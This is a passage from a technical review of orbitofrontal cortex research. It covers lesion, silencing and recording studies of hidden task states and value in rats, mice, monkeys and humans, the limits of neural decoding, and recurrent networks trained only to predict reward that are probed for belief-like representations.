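| Long delay to short | Only drop | 1, falling to 0 | 0.5 throughout | No change |
| Long delay to two drops | First | 1, falling to 0 | 0.5, falling to 0 | Fell |
| Long delay to two drops | Second | 1, falling to 0 | 1, falling to 0.5 | Fell |
| One drop to two drops | Second | 1, falling to 0 | 0.5 throughout | Fell |

In 30 neurons from rats that had sham surgery, firing fell over the block in all four cases, as the model with separate states predicts. In 50 neurons from lesioned rats, firing matched the merged-state model in the first three cases. In the fourth, the model predicts no change, but firing fell. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to a third drop of reward, which the experimenters sometimes added by hand in the last block when a rat seemed to be losing interest. Nobody recorded its timing, but the researchers could see it in 13 of the 14 examples they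 examined, and the model fits once they include it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and repeating the last block without the extra drop would test it directly.

The results count against the view that the OFC supplies the value estimates the brain uses to compute prediction errors. If it did, rats without an OFC could not predict rewards at all, and firing to reward would have stayed the same throughout every block.

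### Mice that start counting rewards again

Vertechi and colleagues designed a task in which the two strategies lead to different behaviour. A mouse poked its nose into one of two ports for water. Only one port was active at a time, and each poke into it delivered water with probability $p_{RWD}$ and made the other port active with probability $p_{SW}$. The active port is a hidden task state because the mouse cannot tell from one unrewarded poke whether it was unlucky or the active port had switched.

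A reward, however, proves that the port was active on that poke. A mouse that infers the state should therefore treat one reward and ten rewards alike, and start its count of failures afresh after either. Suppose $p_{SW} = 0.3$ and the last poke paid. The chance that the port is still active is 0.7. If the next poke fails, that chance drops to

$$\frac{0.7\,(1-p_{RWD})}{0.7\,(1-p_{RWD}) + 0.3}$$

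which is 0.19 when an active port pays 90 percent of the time and 0.62 when it pays 30 percent of the time. The mouse should tolerate more failures in the second case. A stimulus-bound mouse would keep a running value for each port instead, so the more rewards it had collected, the longer it would persist.

In the first three days, eighteen mice showed the stimulus-bound pattern, tolerating more failures after many rewards than after few. By days 10 to 12, the number of rewards no longer affected how many failures they tolerated. In another experiment, the researchers silenced the OFC in six mice and the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex in six others, using light to activate inhibitory neurons during half of the visits to a port. Seven control mice received light that had no effect on their neurons.

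Silencing either region made mice stay longer on average, through 0.41 more failures for the OFC and 0.48 more for the cingulate. Silencing the cingulate lengthened visits by a similar proportion in every condition, but the effect of silencing the OFC depended on the odds. With the OFC silenced, mice tolerated 1.52 more failures in the hardest condition and 0.19 fewer in the easiest. They also became sensitive to past rewards again, as the slope of failures against rewards rose by 0.36 (standard error 0.10). Silencing the cingulate did not measurably change this slope.

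Six animals per region is a small sample, though each made many visits. Vertechi and colleagues acknowledge that a mouse could behave this way without computing probabilities. It could learn by trial and error to fully reset the value it assigns to the port after any reward, and to lower that value after each failure at a rate suited to the conditions. The experiment also does not determine whether the OFC stores the task state, updates it, or gives other regions access to it.

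### Waiting for water in hidden blocks

Schiereck, Pérez-Rivera and colleagues studied how long rats would wait for water in *Neural dynamics in the orbitofrontal cortex reveal cognitive strategies* (2024), published in *Neuron* in 2025 as *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference*. A tone signalled how much water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres, and the water arrived after an unpredictable delay averaging 2.5 seconds. No water came on 15 to 25 percent of trials. The rat could give up at any moment and start another trial, so how long it waited on trials without water measures how much it valued the offer.

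The offers came in blocks of 40 completed trials. Low blocks offered 5, 10 or 20 microlitres, high blocks offered 20, 40 or 80, and the mixed blocks between them offered all five amounts. No cue indicated which block the rat was in. An offer of 20 microlitres was the best available in a low block and the worst in a high one, where waiting for it meant missing better offers. Across 349 trained rats, the wait for 20 microlitres was about 10 percent shorter in high blocks than in low ones.

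The model behind this measure follows from a simple rule. Let $R$ be the offer, $\tau$ the average delay, $C$ the probability that the water is coming at all, and $\kappa$ the average reward per second that the rat gives up by waiting. As time passes without water, the chance $p$ that it is still coming falls. The rat should leave when its expected reward per second, $pR/\tau$, has dropped to $\kappa$. Solving for the time gives

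$$t = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{R-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

and the fitted model multiplies this by a scaling factor. The simulated rat uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable block and then applies that block's fixed $\kappa$. The rival model has no blocks. It sets the wait in proportion to the current offer divided by a term that grows with the sum of the last 60, so it adapts gradually to richer or poorer times.

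The two models' predictions differ most just after a mixed block begins. An offer of 80 microlitres after a low block, or of 5 after a high one, proves that the block has changed. After one such offer, expert rats waited equally long whichever block had come before, as the inference model predicts. In their first 15 sessions with the blocks, the same rats had already waited less in high blocks than in low ones, but the previous block still affected their waits after such an offer, as the gradual model predicts.

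Schiereck and colleagues then infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the lateral OFC on both sides in nine expert rats. Whether a block was high or low then had less effect on how long the rats waited (p = 0.008). The slope of waiting time against offered volume, measured in mixed blocks, did not change significantly (p = 0.164), so the rats could still tell a good offer from a bad one. On trials 15 to 20 of a block, silenced rats showed no significant difference between high and low blocks, but the difference had appeared by trials 35 to 40. These data show a delay in inferring the block, although Neuroscience News reported in *Brain’s Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* that silencing eliminated this ability.

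The previous offer still had no detectable effect on how long the silenced rats waited, so they had not gone back to the gradual strategy either. Adding random lapses in updating to the model best reproduced their behaviour. In a lapse, the simulated rat fails to carry its revised belief over to the next trial and starts again from the belief it held before. An offer of 80 microlitres that should have ruled out a low block then has no lasting effect.

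This interpretation depends on comparing models, and it has changed once. Schiereck (2022), in the conference abstract *Orbitofrontal cortex is required to infer hidden task states*, attributed the deficit to a less informative prior, meaning that the rats made poorer use of their knowledge of block lengths and transitions. In the later simulations, a worse prior neither shrank the block effect nor slowed the transitions. The OFC might instead store the value of each kind of block, since $\kappa$ is an average reward. Making the three values of $\kappa$ more alike shrank the block effect, but it didn't slow the transitions as silencing did. The muscimol also reached the neighbouring insula and the ventral OFC, so the experiment doesn't show that the function belongs to the lateral OFC alone.

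### Recordings from expert and naive rats

The same study recorded 10,605 neurons in 42 rats, some expert and some new to the blocks. The researchers summarised each session with a statistical model containing ten quantities that vary within a trial and one that changes only from trial to trial. They fitted the model to the neurons' spikes without giving it any information about the task.

The slow quantity carried a little information about the block in both groups, 0.025 in experts and 0.010 in naive rats, on a scale where perfect knowledge of the block would score above 1. In experts, it jumped to the same level after the first offer that revealed a mixed block, whichever block had come before. In naive rats, it made no such jump and depended on the size of the previous offer, as a running average would. Individual neurons that responded to the block also differed between the groups, firing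 more strongly in experts than in naive rats when an offer revealed that the neuron's less preferred block had ended.

The researchers could decode the block from OFC activity in both groups, even though only the experts were inferring it. Decoding alone would not have revealed this difference. It also would not have singled out the OFC, because the researchers could decode the block about equally well from visual, piriform (smell-related) and motor cortex. Of these, only motor cortex also responded to the revealing offers, perhaps because rats move differently when their expectations change.

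Schiereck and colleagues suspect that naive rats can do without the OFC, but the study doesn't establish this. They did not silence the OFC in naive rats, because the rats would have learned the blocks before providing enough data.

### Value signals that serve learning

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, found that the OFC does represent value. Their rats first chose one of two ports. Each choice led to one of two outcome ports 80 percent of the time and to the other 20 percent of the time, and the rat had to visit whichever outcome port lit up. One outcome port gave a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and the two swapped at unpredictable moments. Because the rats chose between the first pair of ports but learned about the second, the researchers could separate values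 used for choosing from values used for learning.

Of 477 units (single neurons or small groups) recorded in six rats, 36 percent tracked the expected value of the outcome port the rat was visiting. Only 7 percent tracked the difference in value between the choices, and 13 percent tracked the value of the chosen option. The researchers silenced the OFC with light in nine other rats. Silencing it during the outcome made the next choice reflect planning from past outcomes less, but silencing it during the choice had no detectable effect.

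This conflicts less than it seems to with a version of the 2014 proposal in which the OFC holds states but no values. The two outcome ports always swap together, so the expected reward rises with the belief that the visited port is the good one. The recordings therefore cannot separate value from belief, as with the rich and poor blocks. In both accounts, the learning also happens outside the OFC but depends on something the OFC supplies.

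The two silencing results are harder to reconcile. When Miller and colleagues silenced the OFC during an outcome, that outcome affected the next choice as usual, but the two preceding trials had less influence. It was as if the rat had lost part of its running estimate but could still use the new outcome. In the lapse model of Schiereck and colleagues, the rat instead loses the new information and keeps its old belief. The tasks and the timing of the silencing differ, and a single account of what the OFC contributes to updating would have to explain both results.

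The separation between learning and choice may also not hold in other tasks. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which mice and monkeys chose between drinks of different flavours and amounts, and disturbing the OFC disrupted the choice on the same trial. They suggest that the OFC may help revise an animal's plans, which happens between trials in their task but could happen during deliberation in the others.

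### Monkeys, the hippocampus and cocaine

Results in monkeys are less clear. *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (Walton, Behrens and colleagues, 2010) reported that macaques with OFC lesions were worse at finding the best of three options after a reversal. The monkeys switched more among all three options, whereas the one-state model would suggest that they keep choosing the old one. Walton and colleagues concluded that the monkeys could no longer credit a reward to the choice that had earned it. Wilson and colleagues reply that the monkeys can still assign credit, but assign it to the wrong state. Miller and colleagues point out a problem for both explanations. When later researchers lesioned the OFC and an adjoining region with a toxin that spared passing fibres, neither crediting nor choice was impaired in this task. Damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex did impair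 crediting, and the rodent OFC may perform some of the functions that this region performs in monkeys.

*Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* reports the effects of silencing individual OFC pathways in two macaques. The monkeys updated the value of items either by experiencing a change in reward or by inferring it from the rules of the task. Silencing the OFC's projection to the caudate nucleus impaired updating from experience, and silencing its projection to the thalamus impaired updating by inference. The 2014 proposal easily explains the second deficit, but the first is a problem for it if the monkeys needed only the items' visible identities. Wilson and colleagues accept that the OFC also represents visible states, but they expected sensory areas to compensate for the loss of the OFC.

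*Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning* reports that inactivating the OFC in 11 mice changed neither their learning rate nor the number of trials they took to reverse. The 2014 proposal predicts this result if the mice were learning values gradually without inferring a hidden state. But without independent evidence of the mice's strategy, any null result could be explained away like this.

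Wilson and colleagues also proposed that only the OFC tells apart states that look the same, but later evidence supports this part of their proposal less well. Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, repeated the dopamine experiment with lesions of the hippocampus, a region better known for memory and navigation. They concluded that the hippocampus is necessary for estimating which block the rat is in, while the OFC supplies information local to the trial, such as which well the rat has gone to. This division cannot be absolute, because the rats waiting for water needed the OFC to keep track of blocks at normal speed. Another region, such as the hippocampus, may also estimate the block, which would explain their slow recovery late in each block. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend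 differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that dopamine neurons in healthy rats responded to an unexpected change of flavour that left the reward's value the same, and that a lesion of either the OFC or the hippocampus abolished this response.

The 2014 proposal stresses telling apart situations that look alike. An animal with a good map of its task must also treat situations that look different as the same when they have the same consequences. *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states by single units* (2026) reports that, after earlier cocaine use, OFC activity generalised less across situations that shared a hidden state, including across different positions in a sequence. This further links OFC activity to hidden states, but it is weaker evidence about what the region does than silencing is, because cocaine acts on much of the brain and the poorer generalisation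 could result from changes elsewhere.

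## What can be read from orbitofrontal activity

Silencing the OFC can show that behaviour depends on it, but not what information its activity contains. To learn that, neuroscientists record the activity and fit a probe to it, which they usually call a decoder or classifier. In people, they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. At each time point, the scanner gives one reading per voxel, a block of tissue about 3 millimetres wide that contains very many neurons.

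### Decoding and its confounds

A decoder uses the pattern across voxels, not just their average. Suppose two voxels read 2 and 1 in one task state, and 1 and 2 in another. The average is 1.5 both times, but subtracting the second reading from the first gives 1 in one state and −1 in the other. A linear decoder extends this to many voxels, or to the firing rates of many neurons, by taking a weighted sum.

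A decoder can distinguish two states by anything that differs between them, including the picture on the screen, the button the person presses, the difficulty of the trial and the reward at stake. In fMRI, the blood response to one trial also lasts more than ten seconds and overlaps with the response to the next few, so if the rules of a task make some states follow others, a decoder may pick up the order of events instead of the states.

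The OFC is also hard to scan. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, warn that the signal from its central part is often weak or distorted, so failing to find something there may be only weak evidence that it is absent. They add that activity related to value in the medial part is easily confused with activity related to automatic bodily responses.

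### A task with sixteen states

Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, tested the 2014 proposal of Wilson and colleagues in people. Each picture showed a face superimposed on a house, and each could be young or old (a modern house counted as young). If participants began by judging the age of the face, they continued until that age changed from one trial to the next. They then had to switch to the house on the following trial, without being cued, and use the age of that first house as the new standard for detecting a change.

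To follow these rules, a participant has to know four facts, each with two possible values: the current category, its age, the previous category, and its age. This gives $2^4 = 16$ states. Only the current age is visible. Only two states can follow each state. For example, a participant who has judged two old faces in a row will judge another face next, and it may be old or young.

Participants earned one cent for each correct answer in every state, so the states hardly differed in value. This avoids the ambiguity of the rich and poor blocks, where any accurate value estimate also revealed the state.

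The 27 participants made errors on only 2.3 percent of trials. A linear classifier identified the correct state out of sixteen from OFC activity 12.2 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. When Schuck and colleagues shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance. They also simulated scans with the same sequence of events and an ordinary response to each picture but no state-specific patterns. The classifier scored 6.8 percent on these, which did not differ reliably from chance, so the order of events is unlikely to explain its accuracy on the real scans.

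They then checked which facts the classifier got right. The percentages below come from a simpler version with eight states, which left out the current age.

| Fact | Visible? | Needed for the task? | Found in OFC activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current category | No | Yes | Yes, 55.5% correct (chance 50%) |
| Previous category | No | Yes | Yes, 53.5% |
| Previous age | No | Yes | Yes, 52.9% |
| Current age | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
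| Category and age two trials ago | No | No | No evidence |

The percentages are close to 50, so a scan reveals very little about the state on any single trial. The evidence is that the small advantage over 50 was consistent across participants. The current age could not be decoded, which fits the idea that the OFC matters most for information the senses do not supply. Schuck and colleagues offer another explanation, that the brain may treat the current age as part of the action rather than the state because it determines the response. They could decode the same age one trial later, when it had become the previous age.

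Schuck and colleagues searched the whole brain and could decode all three hidden facts only in a patch of the medial OFC, although they did not correct this result for the number of places searched. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, notes that the 2014 paper had tentatively placed these states in the lateral OFC. Schuck and colleagues urge caution about the location because scanners lose less signal in the medial part.

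Participants whose states were easier to decode made fewer errors (a correlation of −0.58, with a 95 percent interval from −0.84 to −0.02). Decoding accuracy averaged 11 percent over the five trials before an error and dropped to 4.2 percent, below chance, on the error itself. Having the wrong state in mind could explain below-chance accuracy, but the figure is imprecise because each participant made only about 11 errors. Participants also made fewer errors when switching between states with more similar activity patterns. These results link OFC activity to performance but do not show that performance depends on it, because a lapse of attention could both make the pattern harder to decode and cause the error. Activity in areas specialised for faces and places also correlated with errors, though more weakly (−0.40).

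### Value on a common scale

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai defend a rival account, in which the OFC's primary function is to compute how much an animal values each good. The account began with recordings that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad made in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two drinks. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of water, it values grape juice three times as much per drop. The researchers could use such choices to measure the value of both drinks on one scale, then look for neurons whose firing varied with that value.

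Orbitofrontal cells recorded while a monkey chose between juices were of three kinds. Some tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group signalled which juice it chose. The values were tied to the juices rather than to places or actions. The firing of a cell that tracked the value of apple juice did not depend on whether the apple juice appeared on the left or the right, and the firing of cells that tracked chosen value did not depend on the direction of the eye movement the monkey used to choose.

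In later recordings, a cell that tracked the value of apple juice did so in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. This matters because an animal that values each good independently of the alternatives cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the cells also adjusted to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate could stand for a small reward in one setting and a large one in another. A brain region receiving these signals would need information about the range to recover the value on a fixed scale.

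The two accounts are hard to tell apart because each can explain much of the other's evidence. Schuck and colleagues suggest that expected reward is often a hidden and important fact about a task, and so part of the task state. Conversely, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss an experiment by Tsujimoto and colleagues in which a cue indicated whether monkeys should stay with the target they had picked on the previous trial or shift to the other one. At the end of each trial, OFC activity differed according to the target the monkey had just picked. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret this activity as representing the identity of a chosen good, like the juice signal. But the monkey's last choice also meets the definition of a hidden task state, since the correct answer on the next trial depends on it and the monkey can no longer see it.

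Barack reviews further problems with both the value account and the state account. OFC neurons encode abstract rules, which the value account does not obviously predict. The state account may be too general to describe the OFC in particular, because the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states, and monkeys with large OFC lesions have followed a strategy that no cue revealed. Some defenders of the value account reply to other counterevidence by distinguishing the values used in choosing from those used in learning.

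*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports direct evidence that the OFC has a role in choosing. Weak electrical stimulation of the monkey OFC disrupted the comparison between two offers without changing the value of either. In rats, however, Miller and colleagues found that silencing the OFC at the moment of choice had no detectable effect.

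### Value and context in the same voxels

In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*, Moneta, Garvert and colleagues (2023) scanned the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) to look for both value and task state. This region is known for value signals and overlaps with the medial OFC. The 35 participants first learned that each of four colours and four directions of movement was worth 10, 30, 50 or 70 points. On each trial of the main task, a cue showed whether colour or movement would count before they chose between two clouds of moving dots.

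The two contexts offered the same values on average, so a classifier could not identify the context from value alone. Moneta and colleagues selected voxels that responded to value, then trained one classifier to identify the value of the best option (30, 50 or 70) and another to identify the context. The value classifier was right 35 percent of the time, a tiny but statistically reliable improvement on the 33 percent expected by chance (p = 0.003).

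The context classifier also performed better than chance. It was trained on trials in which the clouds had only one feature, so that coloured dots moved at random and dots moving in a particular direction were grey. The context was obvious on those trials, but the classifier still identified it on trials where every cloud had both a colour and a direction. However, Moneta and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier would also succeed with activity from any region sensitive to particular colours and directions.

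On trials where the context classifier's evidence for the correct context was stronger, the value classifier's evidence for the correct value tended to be stronger too (p = 0.002). Moneta and colleagues propose that the context signal helps to select the values that apply. A simpler explanation is that both signals were clearer when the participant was alert or the scan was less noisy.

Another result is harder to explain in that way. The vmPFC also carried the value that the best option would have had in the other context, which participants knew they should ignore. The signal for the relevant value was weaker when this irrelevant value was higher, as though the two were competing. A stronger context signal was associated with weaker competition (p = 0.022). Participants in whom context and value were less closely linked were slowed more when the two features favoured different clouds (correlation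 −0.39). The researchers did not manipulate the context signal, so they could not test whether it caused any of these effects.

### How one population can carry both

Neurons in the OFC often respond to several variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Suppose an option has value $v$ and the task state $s$ is either 1 or −1. One neuron fires at a rate of $v + s$ and another at $v - s$, relative to their resting rates. Neither neuron alone reveals the value, but adding the two rates gives $2v$ and subtracting them gives $2s$. Another brain region could therefore read either variable by weighting the two neurons differently.

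With more neurons, we can write the activity as a list of numbers

$$h = v\,a + s\,b$$

where the list $a$ gives each neuron's response to value and $b$ its response to the state. Weighting the neurons by $a$ and adding up the results gives

$$a^{\top} h = v\,\lVert a \rVert^2 + s\,(a^{\top} b)$$

The second term is interference from the state. It is zero if $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal (at right angles) and small if they are nearly orthogonal. In the two-neuron example, $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, -1)$ are orthogonal, so the term is zero.

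Moneta, Grossman and Schuck, in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, use this arrangement to reconcile the two accounts. They cite recordings in which most OFC neurons in monkeys responded to both the flavour and the probability of a juice reward, while the population encoded the two along nearly orthogonal directions. A region could then represent many details of a task and still supply a value signal that keeps the same meaning throughout the task. Mixed selectivity is common across the frontal cortex, though, so finding it in the OFC does little to show how the OFC's function differs from that of its neighbours.

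In this scheme, the direction for value is the same in every state. In a stronger form of state dependence, value would have one direction, $a_A$, when the animal is in state A and another, $a_B$, in state B.

### Two sets of values in monkeys

Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, tested for this in two macaques. The monkeys chose between pictures worth different amounts of apple juice, and a cue at the start of each trial showed which of two sets of values applied. In state A, a picture of a lollipop might be worth four drops and a picture of a postbox one drop, and in state B these values were swapped. The cue vanished before the pictures appeared, so the monkeys had to remember the state. Each state had two cues and each value had two pictures, so the researchers could separate responses to meaning from responses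 to appearance. Both monkeys chose the better picture on more than 90 percent of trials.

While the cue was on the screen, hippocampal neurons were more likely than OFC neurons to encode the state. During the choice, OFC neurons were more likely to encode it. Hippocampal neurons that responded strongly to value in one state tended to do so in the other, but OFC neurons showed no such consistency, and some tracked value in only one state.

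In each region as a whole, the activity for the four values lay roughly along a line in each state. Aligning the lines for the two states required a rotation of 34 degrees in the hippocampus and 77 degrees in the OFC. If the codes differ only by this rotation, a probe fitted along the value direction in state A picks up a share of state B's value signal equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 83 percent in the hippocampus but only 22 percent in the OFC.

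Elston and Wallis conclude that the OFC does not use a common currency for value. Their result rules out a single code that stays fixed across the two states, but a common scale may still be available. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ have length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them, a region that weights the neurons by $a_A + a_B$ receives $v(1 + \cos\theta)$ from the value signal in either state, which is $1.22\,v$ at 77 degrees. A probe fitted in one state would miss this shared scale.

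Elston and Wallis also reject a strict version of the state account, in which the OFC mainly holds the map of the task. In their view, the hippocampus holds the states, and the OFC uses them to value the options. Earlier studies had found that the value code did not change with context, but Elston and Wallis point out that those studies only changed which juices were on offer. In their own task, the same picture was worth more in one state than in the other, and such conflicts may lead the brain to keep separate value codes.

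Elston and Wallis found that few OFC neurons changed their firing rate with the state while the cue was showing, so a probe given only firing rates would have found almost no sign of the state there. But many of the neurons that would encode the state later, during the choice, were already firing in time with a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second, and they followed it more closely in the state they would later prefer. The hippocampus shared this rhythm and tended to lead it. Elston and Wallis propose that the rhythm carries the state from the hippocampus to the OFC, but they did not test this by disrupting the rhythm, and they allow that a third region may coordinate the two.

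Foraging rats show a similar arrangement. *Opposing, multiplexed information in lateral and ventral orbitofrontal cortex* (2025) reports that the lateral OFC represented the value of a reward, and the ventral OFC the opportunity cost of waiting for it, meaning what the rat could gain elsewhere. The balance between the two tracked whether the rat approached a reward or left, and it shifted when rewards were scarce or the rat was hungry. Both signals lasted through every stage of an encounter with a reward, but different clusters of cells carried them at each stage. Value could therefore be read from the overall level of activity, and task state from which cells were active. A probe fitted to the cells active at one stage could lose the value signal at the next, even though the value was still represented.

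### States that showed up elsewhere

Vaidya, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, expected to find hidden task states in the OFC and the hippocampus. Their participants played a photographer selling pictures in three goblin kingdoms with different tastes. Each kingdom had three background scenes, and participants had to infer which scenes belonged to which kingdom from the pictures that sold in each scene. They then learned the prices of new kinds of picture in one scene per kingdom, and finally had to sell those pictures in the other six scenes without feedback.

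The 16 people who went on to be scanned were right 96 percent of the time from the first trial of this last phase, so they must have carried over what they had learned. They also responded more slowly when a new scene belonged to a different kingdom than when it belonged to the same one, which suggests they were still using the kingdoms rather than just memorised answers.

Vaidya and colleagues measured how similar brain activity patterns were between each pair of conditions. Scenes from the same kingdom produced similar patterns in the lateral prefrontal cortex and parts of the parietal cortex. In the OFC as a whole, they found a robust signal for expected value but none for the kingdom. A finer search found signs of the kingdom in the central OFC but none in the hippocampus.

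This counts against the idea that the OFC is the main store of every task state, but less against the 2014 proposal than it first appears. Participants had learned which kingdom each scene belonged to before the scans, and the scene stayed on the screen throughout the trial, so they could tell the state from what they saw. Schuck and colleagues' participants had to remember the previous trial. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that the OFC may matter more while people are still forming the states or are uncertain which one applies, but they did not scan the learning phases. They could also have missed a weak signal, because they scanned only 16 people and the OFC is hard to scan well.

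### Information that returns when it matters

All the subjects in these recordings had practised their tasks, and practice can hide information. Hart, Bahena and Schoenbaum (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously recovers latent information about outcomes upon devaluation*, recorded OFC neurons while rats learned a task in which odours signalled both the response to make and the flavour of the reward. The flavour was irrelevant to the task. As the rats learned, OFC activity came to represent what the task required, and information about flavour became latent. When the researchers then fed the rats one flavour until they were sated, which lowers that flavour's value but not the other's, information about flavour spontaneously reappeared in the OFC.

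A probe run only on well-practised sessions could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that the OFC no longer distinguished the flavours. A negative result under familiar conditions shows only that the probe did not find the variable there. The signal may have been too weak to detect, or the connections between neurons may have stored the information without producing much activity. In either case, the researcher would have to change which facts matter in the task and then probe again.

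The second probe also needs new training. If the code changes direction between conditions, as the value code did in the monkeys' OFC, a probe fitted to the old activity may fail on the new activity, and a researcher who tests only that probe could wrongly conclude that the information is missing.

Similarly, if a probe found no sign of the coin's position on ordinary training levels, the coin agent's network might still be able to represent it when the coin moves. A trained network is in one respect easier to test than a rat, because a researcher can freeze its weights. Anything that appears in its activity under new conditions must then come from the new input and what the network had already learned, whereas a rat may learn something new as it fills up on one flavour.

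Moneta, Grossman and Schuck describe a mechanism that could keep unused information available. In simulated networks, a learned gate can turn down an irrelevant input without erasing what the network has learned about it, and opening the gate makes that information immediately usable again. They also describe a study in which people were told to use one feature of a picture, but the other feature later became useful without any announcement. Some participants noticed and abruptly changed how they chose. Scans showed their medial prefrontal cortex processing the second feature before their choices changed, so repeated probing during the task could have predicted the new behaviour.

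## Networks trained only to predict reward

Artificial networks avoid many of the difficulties of recording from the OFC. Researchers can record every unit, and if they design the task, they can calculate the exact belief state at each step. Hennig and colleagues used these advantages to study the value network, a recurrent network trained only to predict future reward. They gave it no description of the task's states and did not explicitly train it to infer them.

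### Two odour tasks

The tasks come from experiments by Starkweather and colleagues, in which mice smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the first task, a reward followed every odour. In the second, 10 percent of trials had no reward, and no signal marked those trials.

Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds and described both tasks with 25 discrete states. Fourteen represent the number of steps since an odour when a reward is coming. The other eleven represent the wait for the next odour. The trial passes through the first ten of these in order, then stays in the last until an odour arrives, which happens with probability 1/8 at each step.

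In the first task, the latest odour or reward always shows whether a reward is coming. In the second, the belief that a reward is coming starts at 0.9 when the odour appears. Reward times cluster around two seconds, so if two seconds pass without a reward, Bayes' rule lowers this belief to about 0.79. If there is still no reward after 2.8 seconds, the belief is zero. A network receives no input during the wait, so it can track this decline only through its memory.

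As a standard of comparison, the researchers built a Belief model. It computes all 25 probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the true rules of the task, and estimates value as a weighted sum of them. Temporal-difference learning sets only the weights. The value network has to learn the rest as well:

$$z_t = f_\phi(z_{t-1},\, o_t), \qquad \hat V_t = w^{\top} z_t + w_0$$

Here $z_t$ is the activity of 50 units, and $o_t$ holds one number for the odour and one for the reward. Bayes' rule has the same form as the first equation, since it computes a new belief from the old belief and the new observation. But the Belief model's rule is fixed in advance, whereas the temporal-difference error adjusts the network's connections $\phi$ together with $w$ and $w_0$. The units are gated, meaning the network learns how much of each unit's earlier activity to keep. The researchers trained twelve networks on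 each task from different random starting weights.

### The match to dopamine

After training, the value network's prediction errors were almost identical to the Belief model's. Both matched a pattern that Starkweather and colleagues had found in mice. Dopamine neurons responded less to later rewards in the first task and more to them in the second. A mouse in the first task can be increasingly sure that the reward will arrive at the next step, so a late reward is hardly a surprise. In the second task, a long wait is also evidence that no reward is coming.

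Neuroscientists had taken the pattern as evidence that the brain computes beliefs and then learns values for them. The value network produces the same pattern without computing beliefs separately, so the dopamine recordings cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Hennig and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex made dopamine responses in the second task resemble those in the first, while the animals' sense of timing seemed intact. This suggests the brain may track different kinds of uncertainty in different circuits, which a single-layer network cannot reproduce.

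The comparison also assumes that dopamine signals a temporal-difference error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes a heated debate over this account and predicts that researchers will either improve it significantly or abandon it.

### Reading beliefs out of the network

To test whether the network's activity resembled beliefs, Hennig and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicted all 25 probabilities from the 50 activations. On new trials, the probe explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in the first task and 67% in the second. Probes of the same kind, fitted to the networks before training, explained 38% and 41%. Another decoder, which predicted the true state, came close to the best performance possible without extra information.

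Learning to output value does not automatically produce this improvement, because value is a single number and the beliefs are 25 numbers. But accurate value estimates at every step can require more information than the current value contains, as the example of the red and green light showed. The linear readout still failed to capture about a third of the variance in the beliefs.

Hennig and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, from 2 to 100 units. The two-unit networks still matched the Belief model's prediction errors, but linear probes recovered the beliefs from them much less well, and the decoder identified the state less accurately. The researchers conclude that a network does not need a belief-like representation to estimate value.

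That conclusion is best supported for beliefs that a linear probe can read. Weighted sums of two activations can vary in only two independent ways, too few to reproduce 25 probabilities. But a two-unit network might still store the time since the last odour as a position along a curve, and an observer who knew the curve could calculate the beliefs from that position. So the poor linear readout doesn't show that the network had discarded the information.

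### What a random network already contains

The scores of 0.38 and 0.41 before training are high for networks that have learned nothing. They are possible because random connections preserve traces of an odour, which fade at different speeds in different units. If one trace shrinks to 90 percent of its size at each step and another to 70 percent, subtracting the second from the first gives a signal that rises, peaks five steps after the odour, and then fades. A probe can combine many such traces to match almost any function of the time since the odour, including a belief, even though the units were never trained to measure time.

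Hennig and colleagues also froze random recurrent connections and trained only the weights that read out value. When they chose the overall strength of the connections well, these networks estimated value nearly as accurately as fully trained ones and reproduced the dopamine patterns. Linear probes could also read beliefs and hidden task states from them. Finding beliefs in a network's activity therefore does not show that training produced them.

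*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) makes this less surprising. It proves that when hidden states change deterministically, a simple linear memory can reproduce the belief exactly, in logarithmic form. The count of payments minus failures in the rich and poor blocks is an example of such a memory.

### How long the network remembers

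Hennig and colleagues found that activity changes over time differently in trained and random networks. They first looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as nothing happens. In the second task, the beliefs have one fixed point, the state of waiting for an odour. In the first task, they may have two. A reward always comes within 2.8 seconds in that task, so the task does not determine what an agent should believe if none arrives, and the agent could go on expecting one forever. Of the 24 trained networks, 22 had a single fixed point, and the other two were trained on the first task.

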